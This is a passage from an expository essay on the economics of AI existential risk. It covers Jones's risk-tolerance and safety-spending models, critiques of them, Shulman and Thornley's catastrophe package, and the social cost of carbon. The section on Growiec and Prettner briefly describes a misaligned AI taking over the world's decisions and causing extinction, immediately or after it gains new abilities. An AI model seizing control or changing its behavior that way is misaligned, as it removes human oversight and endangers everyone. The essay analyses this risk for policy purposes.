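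Jones's later summaries give lower cutoffs than the working paper. SIEPR quotes him in May 2024 as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. His slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), which review the published article, give cutoffs of 33% for logarithmic utility, "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3, and 25% for halved mortality. A change in discounting is one likely reason for the lower cutoffs. The version that Houlden explains uses one discount rate within a person's life and another between generations. Later generations would be rich even without AI, so giving them more weight lowers the value of faster growth relative to the value of the lives at risk. In every version, growth justifies a risk of a few percent at most when γ is 2 or 3, and longer life justifies about 25%.

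### Why longer life counts for so much

Halving mortality would matter far more than faster growth. If AI halved mortality but left consumption growing at 2%, the formula would give a cutoff of 26% with γ = 2.

Extra wealth adds to the utility of each year, which is already close to its limit, while lower mortality adds years. At a discount rate of 1%, an average life of 100 years is worth 50 years today, and one of 200 years is worth about 67. A person who accepts a 25% chance of immediate death in exchange for the longer life breaks even, because 75% of 67 is about 50. Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units". For someone who cares only about their own survival, dying from cancer is as bad as dying from AI, so only the total risk matters.

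The same logic applies in the simpler model if AI makes the population grow. Houlden shows that growth at a rate n while AI runs directly offsets the yearly extinction risk δ, so the stopping rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n). If n is at least as large as δ, one more year of AI always looks worthwhile. Houlden mentions a notorious consequence of this reasoning. A planner who maximizes expected total welfare will accept a 50% chance of extinction if the other 50% brings slightly more than double the welfare, and will keep accepting the same gamble. After ten gambles, the chance that anyone is alive is 1 in 1,024.

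Jones assumes that mortality halves on the day AI arrives, which is generous because new treatments would surely take time. This matters little, since the cutoff for γ = 2 would still be about 23% if the fall came 20 years later. Jones also makes a conservative assumption, that everyone would live 100 more years on average without AI, whatever their age. A real 40-year-old has about 40. The same calculation gives a break-even risk of about 36% for a person with 40 years left and 42% for one with 20, because older people have more to gain from an early cure for aging and less to lose from extinction.

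In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the choice from the standpoint of people now alive. He compares them to a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success would give the patient many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they discount later years, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom finds it plausible that people alive today would have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence came reasonably soon.

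A rough calculation illustrates his point about timing. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.7%, die each year. If superintelligence would give survivors extremely long lives, about 0.7% of people now alive would miss that chance with each year of delay. A one-year delay would then raise the average life expectancy of people now alive only if it cut the one-time extinction risk by roughly 0.7 percentage points. Some safety work might achieve that if the risk is 10%, but none could if the risk is 0.5%, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk.

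The weakest step in the argument from longevity is the assumption that the health gains require the dangerous system. If a narrow medical system could halve mortality without the power to kill everyone, the extra years of life would be no reason to accept the risk from a general one. Jones himself lists a focus on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, among the possible ways to reduce the risk. Only the health gains that require the dangerous system should count in its favor, and nobody knows how large they are.

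### More weight on the future

In the second model, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk, as long as AI leaves mortality unchanged. If ρ − b falls from 1% to −0.45%, the risk cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. The cutoff drops to zero as r approaches zero, because the planner would be risking an endless future and even infinite consumption improves each year of it by only a limited amount.

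With halved mortality the result reverses, and the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, which Jones calls the surprise. The cutoff rises this much because the calculation divides by the rate r, which falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it. The future with AI therefore counts for about eleven times as much, so a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is nearly enough to justify the risk.

The eleven-fold difference comes from population growth. The birth rate stays fixed in the model, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. Jones uses a second example to show that this faster growth isn't important. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year, and AI doubles their lifespans, which eventually doubles the population. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. An earlier draft by Jones reaches about the same figure for a world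 that would otherwise last 10,000 years, with a million births a year and a population that rises from 100 million to 200 million.

But the assumption about births matters, since 50% is far below 91%. The result supports the weaker claim that concern for the future doesn't guarantee caution when AI also lengthens lives. The 91% figure deserves little weight, because it depends on exponential population growth that no planet could sustain.

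### Growth without AI

The simpler model has no growth unless AI is running, which makes refusing AI look worse than it is. Houlden adds 2% yearly growth after the AI is switched off and lets the risk unfold over time. For nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), with 10% growth and a yearly risk of 1%, these changes cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

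The stopping rule shows why. With logarithmic utility, background growth of g₀ and a discount rate of ρ, it becomes

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

The first term is smaller than before because AI adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10. The second term appears because people who would grow richer anyway have a more valuable future to lose. At a discount rate of 4%, the right side is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and v reaches that level after 15 years.

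With γ = 2, the same change leaves no reason to start at any discount rate below 7%. Jones's first table gives 4.5 years and a 4% risk only because it assumes that the alternative is permanent stagnation. Houlden describes the effect of background growth as fairly modest overall, and it is modest when AI brings 30% growth a year, since 2% is small by comparison.

### The option to wait

Neither of Jones's models lets the planner wait for a safer AI. He acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered, and says his calculations apply once it can't be.

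Houlden tests a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%. The pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. He reports that it raises welfare, by up to 3.27%, only when utility has little curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In his other cases welfare falls because the pause delays the benefits. These losses are hard to reproduce. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives a gain of about 0.2% with γ = 2, a 4% discount rate and a cut in risk to 0.9%.

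Houlden also calculates the best length for a pause if the yearly risk falls steadily during it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. In the original results, a planner with higher γ would not pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had found a local optimum rather than the best overall choice, and that corrected code finds pauses worthwhile in cases where the original found none. His posted table still shows the old figures, so it should not be used as evidence against pausing.

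In Jones's second model, delaying a perfectly safe AI by five years lowers total welfare by 0.9% if γ = 2 and AI brings 10% growth with no change in mortality. The loss is 3.5% with logarithmic utility, and about 3% with γ = 2 and halved mortality. For a planner with γ = 2 who cares only about growth, a one-time risk of 4% is low enough to adopt AI today, but lowering that risk to 3.4% would be enough to justify a five-year delay. A risk below the cutoff therefore means only that adopting AI now is better than never adopting it.

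Waiting can also reveal how dangerous the technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed, as Jones summarizes it, that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible. A planner who could undo the harm might adopt early and correct mistakes later, but extinction is completely irreversible because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

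Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is safe and a 20% chance that it carries a 20% extinction risk. The average risk is 4%, below the cutoff of 4.9%, so the planner would adopt AI today if the choice were now or never. But suppose five years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is, and the planner could wait and adopt only the safe kind. The expected gain over a world without AI would then be about 3.6 times as large as from adopting today, even though the benefits would start five years later. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would only postpone the growth.

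### When AI makes the decisions

In Jones's model, AI is a technology that people choose to use. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study what happens if AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the world's main decisions. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the faster growth that follows, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk.

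Their best case, which they call cornucopia, is an AI whose goals match human flourishing and which runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. Once machines can do all the work, output can grow as fast as people and machines add computers and robots. They put this growth at 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's Law. The bad cases start from an AI with the wrong goals. In one, everyone dies immediately after the AI takes over. In others, extinction comes later, because a risk that has been building up unnoticed is realized or because the AI learns something or gains an ability that changes its behavior.

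They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even when that risk is low. If no spending can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. As in Jones's models, only unbounded utility overturns this result, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

Willingness to pay can be so high because, in Jones's utility function, extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while staying alive remains very valuable to them. With γ = 2, an average American would give up 37.5% of consumption today to remove a one-time risk of 10%. If AI had tripled that person's consumption, they would give up two-thirds, which would return them to today's level. At ten times today's consumption, they would give up 87%.

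Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they regard their estimate of the danger as conservative. But they also assume that a takeover happens and can't be reversed. If people kept control of such systems, or could regain it, the risk would be lower and the payment smaller, though the comparison between wealth and survival would stay the same.

### The missing planner

All of these models have a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests, but companies make the actual decisions, and their preferences may differ from those of the people they put at risk. SIEPR quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. For 10% growth, a founder with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a one-time risk of up to 35%, while someone with γ = 2 would accept at most 4.9%. At a risk of 10%, the founder would go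 ahead even though the other person would want them to stop.

Competition makes this worse. A company that expects a rival to release a system with a 10% extinction risk may see releasing its own, with an 8% risk, as the responsible choice. If both release and the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17%. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition will push people to hand more decisions to AI, because anyone who keeps slower human judgment in the loop will lose out to those who don't. If they are right, no one will be able to act on their advice to the planner, and their results are best read as a measure of how much the world stands to lose without coordination.

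The models also assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, so everyone receives some compensation for the risk. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, a worker whose income kept growing at 2% would still bear the full extinction risk, and that worker's cutoff would be zero unless AI also made them healthier. A risk below the average person's cutoff can therefore be one that most people would refuse.

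Finally, the planner counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that treating extinction as worse could lead to more cautious cutoffs. Suppose the planner also values humanity's survival for its own sake, as highly as all the individual welfare in a future without AI, which doubles what is at stake. With γ = 2, the cutoff for fast growth falls by about half, from 4.9% to 2.5%, and with halved mortality it falls by about two-fifths, from 29% to 17%.

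## How much it is worth spending to lower the risk

The models in the previous section are about whether to use a dangerous AI at all. If companies are going to build it anyway, a government can still pay to make it less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the cases he tries, even if he gives no weight to future generations. The figures below come from his March 2025 draft, and his August 2025 slides repeat the main ones.

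### The Covid comparison

Covid killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate that Jones puts at about 0.3%. People stayed at home to avoid the virus, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. A more basic problem is that the 0.3% died despite the precautions, while the price per life depends on how many deaths the precautions prevented. If they prevented as many deaths as occurred, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life at today's output per head, and if they prevented a tenth as many, about $11 million. The comparison is therefore compatible with almost any VSL.

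People who stayed at home mainly reduced their own risk, and a government buying vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, as Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper. But money spent on preventing extinction protects everyone, whether or not they paid.

Jones had a better argument in an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which used the VSL instead of people's behavior. They found that, with an expected mortality rate of 0.44%, Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. His AI model applies the same method but also accounts for how much risk the money removes.

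### The rule for spending

In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. Survivors go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a utility of V. The factor β discounts that utility because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to make

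u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

as large as possible. One more dollar of spending costs u′(c) in utility today and gains −δ′(x) · βV in expected utility later. (The minus sign is there because δ falls as x rises.) At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) · c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income spent on safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s), so

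s/(1 − s) = [−δ′(x) · x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c) · c)].

In words, the right side is the effectiveness of spending, times the extinction risk, times the value of life. Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption, and Jones uses $10 million / $56,000, or about 180. (His earlier paper put consumption at $40,000. At $56,000, the life-year ratio would be about 4.5 instead of 6.)

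For a cautious estimate, Jones assumes that spending 1% more lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its level, and that the one-time risk is 1%. This gives

s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so s is also about 1.8%. In dollars, the same calculation is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. That is the total for the whole effort. If the effort lasts ten years, it comes to $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption.

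### The risk function and the results

To go beyond this estimate, Jones needs to specify how the risk responds to money. His function is easiest to read if n is total spending, measured in years of GDP:

δ = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)ⁿ].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one-half. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and unlimited spending would lower it to 0.5%. These assumptions seem pessimistic about safety research.

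The other baseline assumptions are a VSL of $10 million, γ = 2, a discount rate of about 1% a year, and ten years until the risk arrives. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have 30 left by then, so Jones values each life at $7.5 million.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year | One-time risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
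| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the risk gives the same 8.3% as halving the VSL because the rule uses only their product. More effective spending can lower the optimal amount, since less money is then needed to achieve the same reduction in risk. To account for future people, Jones assumes a single future generation as large as today's population and values each of those lives at twice that of a 40-year-old because they start at birth. This triples the value of survival and nearly doubles the spending.

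Jones then solved the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%, VSLs from $5 million to $15 million and almost any degree of effectiveness. The best spending share averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%, and the best share is zero in 13% of the simulations.

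### A mismatch between costs and benefits

These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of a $56,000 income for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. Jones estimates that a person would be willing to pay 60% of one year's income to remove all of the removable risk, yet his baseline spends 158% of a year's income to remove two-thirds of it.

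The cause seems to be mismatched units. The model treats the ten years as one period and sets total income over that period to 1. On this scale, a life worth $10 million should be entered as 18, because $10 million is about 18 times what a person consumes in ten years. Jones enters 180, the ratio to one year's consumption. The equation then includes ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost, which makes spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is. The results were still circulating in January 2026, when Gilson reported the 8% average from the simulations.

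With consistent units, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline improves the chance of survival by an amount worth about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. If everything else stays the same, spending is worthwhile only when the one-time risk is above about 2.4%.

Jones's percentages are still useful, however. The rule multiplies the risk by the value of life, so overstating either one by a factor of ten has the same effect. The 15.8% is therefore the correct answer for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% is correct for a risk of 5%. Those risks are the medians from the last two surveys of AI researchers. Someone who accepts them as the extinction risk over the next decade can still accept Jones's conclusion, but someone who thinks the risk is 1% can accept it only by being more optimistic about safety research than Jones is in his baseline.

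The simulation results change more. By a rough recalculation, about five in six simulations would give zero as the amount worth spending, instead of one in three. If the risk can be as high as 10%, about half would give zero.

### When spending nothing is right

In the model, the best amount to spend is zero whenever the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. This happens if the risk is very small, if money can remove very little of it, or if each dollar removes too little. In Jones's units, lowering the risk to 0.1% is enough on its own to make the best amount zero, and so is cutting either φ or ξ to a fifth of its baseline value.

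The best amount to spend on safety research can be zero even when AI is too dangerous to build. Suppose AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 30% and no amount of research can change that. Spending on research would then be wasted, but the case against building the AI would be overwhelming. Zero spending could also be best because the risk is tiny, which would justify going ahead. A simulation result of zero therefore doesn't show whether AI is safe enough to use.

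The zeros also depend on the shape of the risk function. In the baseline, the first dollar reduces risk only 1.4 times as much as the average dollar would if the country spent an entire year's GDP, about $29 trillion. The gap is larger in real programs, because people start with the cheapest and most promising measures. Suppose the first $10 billion removed just 1% of the removable risk, or 0.005 percentage points. It would save 17,000 American lives on average, worth $170 billion at a VSL of $10 million. The baseline function doesn't allow for such high early returns, so a zero from it is a poor reason to cancel a small budget for safety research, though it is a better reason to doubt that trillions of dollars would be well spent.

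### What survives Lashkari's objections

Lashkari praises Jones for taking on an important question despite the lack of data, and then questions almost every part of the answer.

Lashkari doubts the parallel with Covid because the disease clearly killed individual people and the cost of avoiding it was well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative. He suggests climate change as another parallel, where trends are easier to predict and the US currently spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. Jones can drop the Covid comparison without much loss because his formula doesn't depend on it. Lashkari also mentions catastrophes that don't kill, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of political power. Including these would raise the amount worth spending, provided the same measures prevent them.

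His question about what the money would buy is much harder to answer. A vaccine program has trials and a price per dose, but Jones has no data on how far a given sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk, so his results depend heavily on what he assumes. Lashkari compares two of Jones's figures. With an effectiveness of 0.01, the formula gives $1,000 per person. The baseline gives 16% of about $86,000, or nearly $14,000 a year, which implies an effectiveness of 0.275. That is more than 27 times the cautious guess of 0.01, and no evidence favors either number.

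The probabilities are unknown too, and Lashkari proposes that a planner who dislikes unknown odds choose the action that does best under the worst plausible probability. If the plausible risks run from 0.01% to 10%, the planner acts as if the risk were 10%, which favors spending far more. But this rule supports a large budget only if the planner has some confidence that safety research works. If the planner is equally unsure about that, the worst case is a 10% risk that no money can reduce, and the rule can favor spending nothing, because spending would only make people poorer before they face the risk.

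*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection to models like Jones's, which assume that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It examines whether such an AI would have reasons to help them instead. If so, δ₀ is lower, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

Lashkari also asks whether spending on safety can be separated from the development of AI, because most of the proposals he has in mind would affect both. The economist Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further, claiming that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. That is too strong if it means that research can do nothing, but it does point to a gap in Jones's model, which treats income growth as fixed however much people spend on safety. If the main safety measure is a delay, the largest losses are slower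 growth and later cures, which no safety budget would include. Deciding whether a delay is worthwhile then requires the models in the previous section. The spending formula still works for measures that don't change the pace of development, such as research on detecting deception in AI systems.

The planner in Jones's model decides only once, but Lashkari, citing Acemoglu and Lensman, notes that people adopt AI and learn about its dangers at the same time. This gives more reason to spend something early, because research that reveals the size of the risk has value even if it doesn't reduce the risk directly. But a government could adjust the amount each year as it learned more, so there is less reason to commit a fixed share of GDP for ten years.

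### Would people pay as much to prevent extinction?

Lastly, Lashkari doubts whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. An earlier section gave reasons to think that extinction is worse. Chevalier looks at what governments spend and finds evidence against this.

Her example is defense against asteroids, which could also destroy a country or all of humanity. She estimates that without any defense, the chance of an asteroid devastating the United States would be 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that US efforts since 2015 have halved this. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, for about $3 billion. With 340 million Americans, the program saves about 4,100 lives on average, at a cost of roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

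The true gap is probably smaller. Around two-fifths of Chevalier's probability comes from asteroids that would destroy only a city, but she counts these as if they killed everyone in the country. Without them, the same method gives about $1.2 million per life, still far below any official VSL.

People may value survival highly even when their government spends little to protect it. Only 9% of the adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defense, and hardly any voter could say whether $300 million a year is too much or too little. Chevalier considers whether people care less about extinction than about the sum of individual deaths, or whether they can't judge tiny risks well enough to press for more money. The second explanation seems more plausible. Her evidence is more useful for predicting what governments will spend than for showing what they should spend.

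She also finds that governments rely on each other. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defense, while other countries spend almost nothing. With AI, a country could benefit from other countries' safety research without contributing. If rich countries restrained their AI companies, poorer countries might use the opportunity to catch up.

### A package of measures with a price

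Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures, which avoids the problem of an abstract risk function. Their package targets AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the three threats behind the 1% risk per American calculated earlier. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic measures | $176.4 billion |
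| Monitoring wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. As in the earlier calculation, each American's risk would fall by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

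Shulman and Thornley then discount that sum as heavily as US guidance allows. They suppose the government spends all the money at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, and they apply a discount rate of 7% a year. The result is $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion, which is well above the $400 billion cost. About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

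They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. With that cut, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost. But both figures for the cut in risk are judgments. They defend the lower one by imagining thousands of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may well be right, but with the conservative assumptions the package fails the cost-benefit test if the true cut is below 0.06 points.

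The argument is less about AI than its conclusion suggests, because pandemic measures account for 94% of the cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in a footnote that these measures would be worth buying just to prevent pandemics as bad as Covid, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing. But the AI part would need only a small effect to be worth funding on its own. By the same conservative method, $10 billion is worth spending if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

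In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion would lower each person's risk by about 0.005 percentage points, less than a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package. Part of the difference is reasonable, because Shulman and Thornley chose promising measures against three threats, while Jones describes spending on one threat, up to a year's GDP and beyond. The rest is a disagreement about how effective the spending would be, and nobody has the data to settle it.

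### Why leave out future generations?

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. Longtermists often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley leave this argument out of their case for government spending because many people reject its premise and because it would justify far too much.

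If the loss of future generations matters overwhelmingly, almost any cut in extinction risk is worth almost any sacrifice by people alive today. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents trained to restart civilization and never left. It would have to raise taxes and cut programs such as Social Security to pay for these measures, and voters would soon remove it. A policy based on what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety doesn't require such sacrifices.

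They also argue that the modest policy would achieve most of what the extreme one could. The best measures against extinction, including AI safety research, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes, and a 10% chance that an escaped germ destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. If safer laboratories halved the first chance, or better monitoring halved the second, the total risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points. Adding the other measure would then cut it by only another 0.25 points.

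Refuges are the main exception. A shelter for a few thousand people would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it would save very few people now alive, but it could prevent human extinction. Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

This is a more cautious way to include the future than the one in Jones's model, where counting one future generation nearly doubles the budget. It measures concern for the future instead of assuming it. But it gives people who don't exist yet only as much weight as present voters choose, which many longtermists would consider the central mistake.

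### The recommended sums and current spending

The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, according to a New York Times column that DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing*. He analyzed databases of grants, so his estimate probably misses much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Growiec and Prettner describe safety spending as close to 0% of global GDP and cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI concern safety. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that the US government was reducing its spending on AI risk.

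The table compares this with the sums above. The last column gives the reduction in one-time extinction risk that would make ten years of spending worthwhile, counting only 340 million American lives at $10 million each and ignoring discounting. Calculating this requires no assumption about how effective the spending is.

| Spending each year for ten years | Amount per year | Cut in risk needed to break even |
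|---|---|---|
| Grants worldwide in 2024 | $0.1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $1 billion | 1 in 340,000 |
| $100 per American (the cautious estimate) | $34 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| A third of 1% of GDP | $100 billion | 1 in 3,400 |
| 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 1 in 1,100 |
| Average of Jones's simulations | $2.5 trillion | 1 in 135 |
| Jones's baseline | $4.9 trillion | 1 in 69 |

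To be worth the money, the baseline spending would have to cut the risk by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the entire 1% risk. At the other end of the table, $1 billion a year is worth spending if it removes 1 part in 3,400 of a 1% risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% should still support that budget if it would remove 1 part in 340 of the risk. Counting lives in the rest of the world at the OECD's average VSL divides each of these required reductions by about six and a half.

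In public, Jones has mostly argued for sums in the middle. In his August 2025 slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion. In January 2026 he told Gilson that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, and that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should be much higher than it is now holds even after the units are corrected, unless safety research is nearly useless or the risk is extremely small. The 1% figure depends much more on unproven research. With Jones's baseline function, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cut a 1% risk by only about 1 in 3,000, well short of the 1 in 1,100 needed to justify the spending.

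It is also unclear whether anyone could spend $310 billion a year well. That is more than the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and about 3,000 times the grants that McAleese counted. A field that grew that fast would run short of experienced researchers long before it spent the money. Jones's model sets one budget for the whole decade, but a real program could start at a few billion dollars a year and grow only as long as the extra money lowered the risk enough to justify spending it.

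Some larger measures would make sense only if countries shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion program that would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their conservative figures, the program is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so the United States shouldn't fund it alone. If a group of countries split the cost, each could gain more than it paid.

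## Charging for risk by the unit of activity

A government that only pays for safety research still lets developers add to the risk for free. It could instead charge them for the risk they add. The social cost of an activity is the money value of all the harm that one more unit of it does to others, and a tax equal to that cost is called a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. If each tonne of a factory's smoke does $10 of harm to the neighbors, a tax of $10 a tonne gives the owner a reason to fit any filter that removes smoke for less than $10 a tonne. If no filter is that cheap, the owner may keep polluting and pay the tax, and the neighbors get nothing unless the government passes the money on to them.

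The best-developed example is the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It already includes deaths, valued using the value of a statistical life.

### From one tonne to a price

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, ran a model of the climate and the world economy up to the year 2300, once with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in 2020 and once without it. The harm per tonne is the difference in damage between the two runs divided by the size of the pulse.

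For deaths, the calculation in each country and year is

extra deaths = extra warming × rise in the death rate per degree × normal number of deaths.

The rise in deaths per degree comes from a review of health studies and differs between ten regions of the world. Multiplying each country's extra deaths in a given year by its VSL for that year gives the damage in dollars.

Most of the damage lies far in the future, so the last step discounts it to today. The discount rate is

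r = ρ + γ · g,

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ is the curvature of utility. Growth matters because a dollar is worth less to people who are richer. With Rennert and colleagues' preferred values, a ρ of 0.2% and a γ of 1.24, growth of 1.5% a year gives a rate of about 2%.

Suppose an extra million tonnes causes 100 deaths in 50 years' time, in countries where the VSL will by then be $2 million. The damage is $200 million, or $200 a tonne. Discounting at 2% a year reduces this to $74 a tonne, and discounting at 3% reduces it to $46.

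The real calculation repeats these steps 10,000 times with different assumptions about growth, emissions and the climate. The mean result is $185 a tonne in 2020 dollars, and 90% of the results fall between $44 and $413. Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185, and lower crop yields for $84. With a discount rate of 3% the mean falls to $80, and with 1.5% it rises to $308.

Another large study, *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020), found much less harm from deaths. Also using a 2% discount rate, it estimated the harm at $36.6 a tonne if emissions stay high and $17.1 if they are moderate. The middle half of its estimates for high emissions runs from −$7.8 to $73.0, so the study could not rule out that an extra tonne saves lives on balance, presumably because fewer people die in warmer winters.

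The US government has used a social cost of carbon to analyze more than 60 major regulations, mostly to decide whether a rule was worth its cost rather than to set a tax. A January 2025 executive order disbanded the federal working group responsible for the official figure. A social cost for AI could be used the same way in benefit-cost analysis, even if no legislature ever turned it into a charge.

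### Deaths in rich and poor countries

Rennert and colleagues start from a US VSL of $10.05 million and scale it to income with an elasticity of 1. A rough calculation using the earlier income groups for the world's population gives an average VSL of about $1.6 million. If climate deaths were spread evenly over those people, valuing each at $10 million instead would raise the $90 to about $560 and the total to about $650. The true change could be larger, because heat kills more people in poor countries, or smaller, because VSLs in those countries will rise as they grow richer.

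Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, finds that how to value lives in poorer and richer countries is now the most consequential choice in calculating the social cost of carbon. Economists used to say this about the discount rate, when their models mostly left deaths out. Shimberg (2023) describes how the EPA first included deaths when it raised its preferred figure from $51 to $190 a tonne, and how it broke with its usual practice by letting the VSL vary with income.

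That choice is justified by the test from the first section, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, argue that the test is weaker for global harms, because rich emitters are even less likely to compensate poor foreigners than to compensate their fellow citizens. Broome rejects the test and would compare people's wellbeing directly, using a year of healthy life as the common measure. Both arguments apply equally to AI, whose developers are concentrated in a few rich countries.

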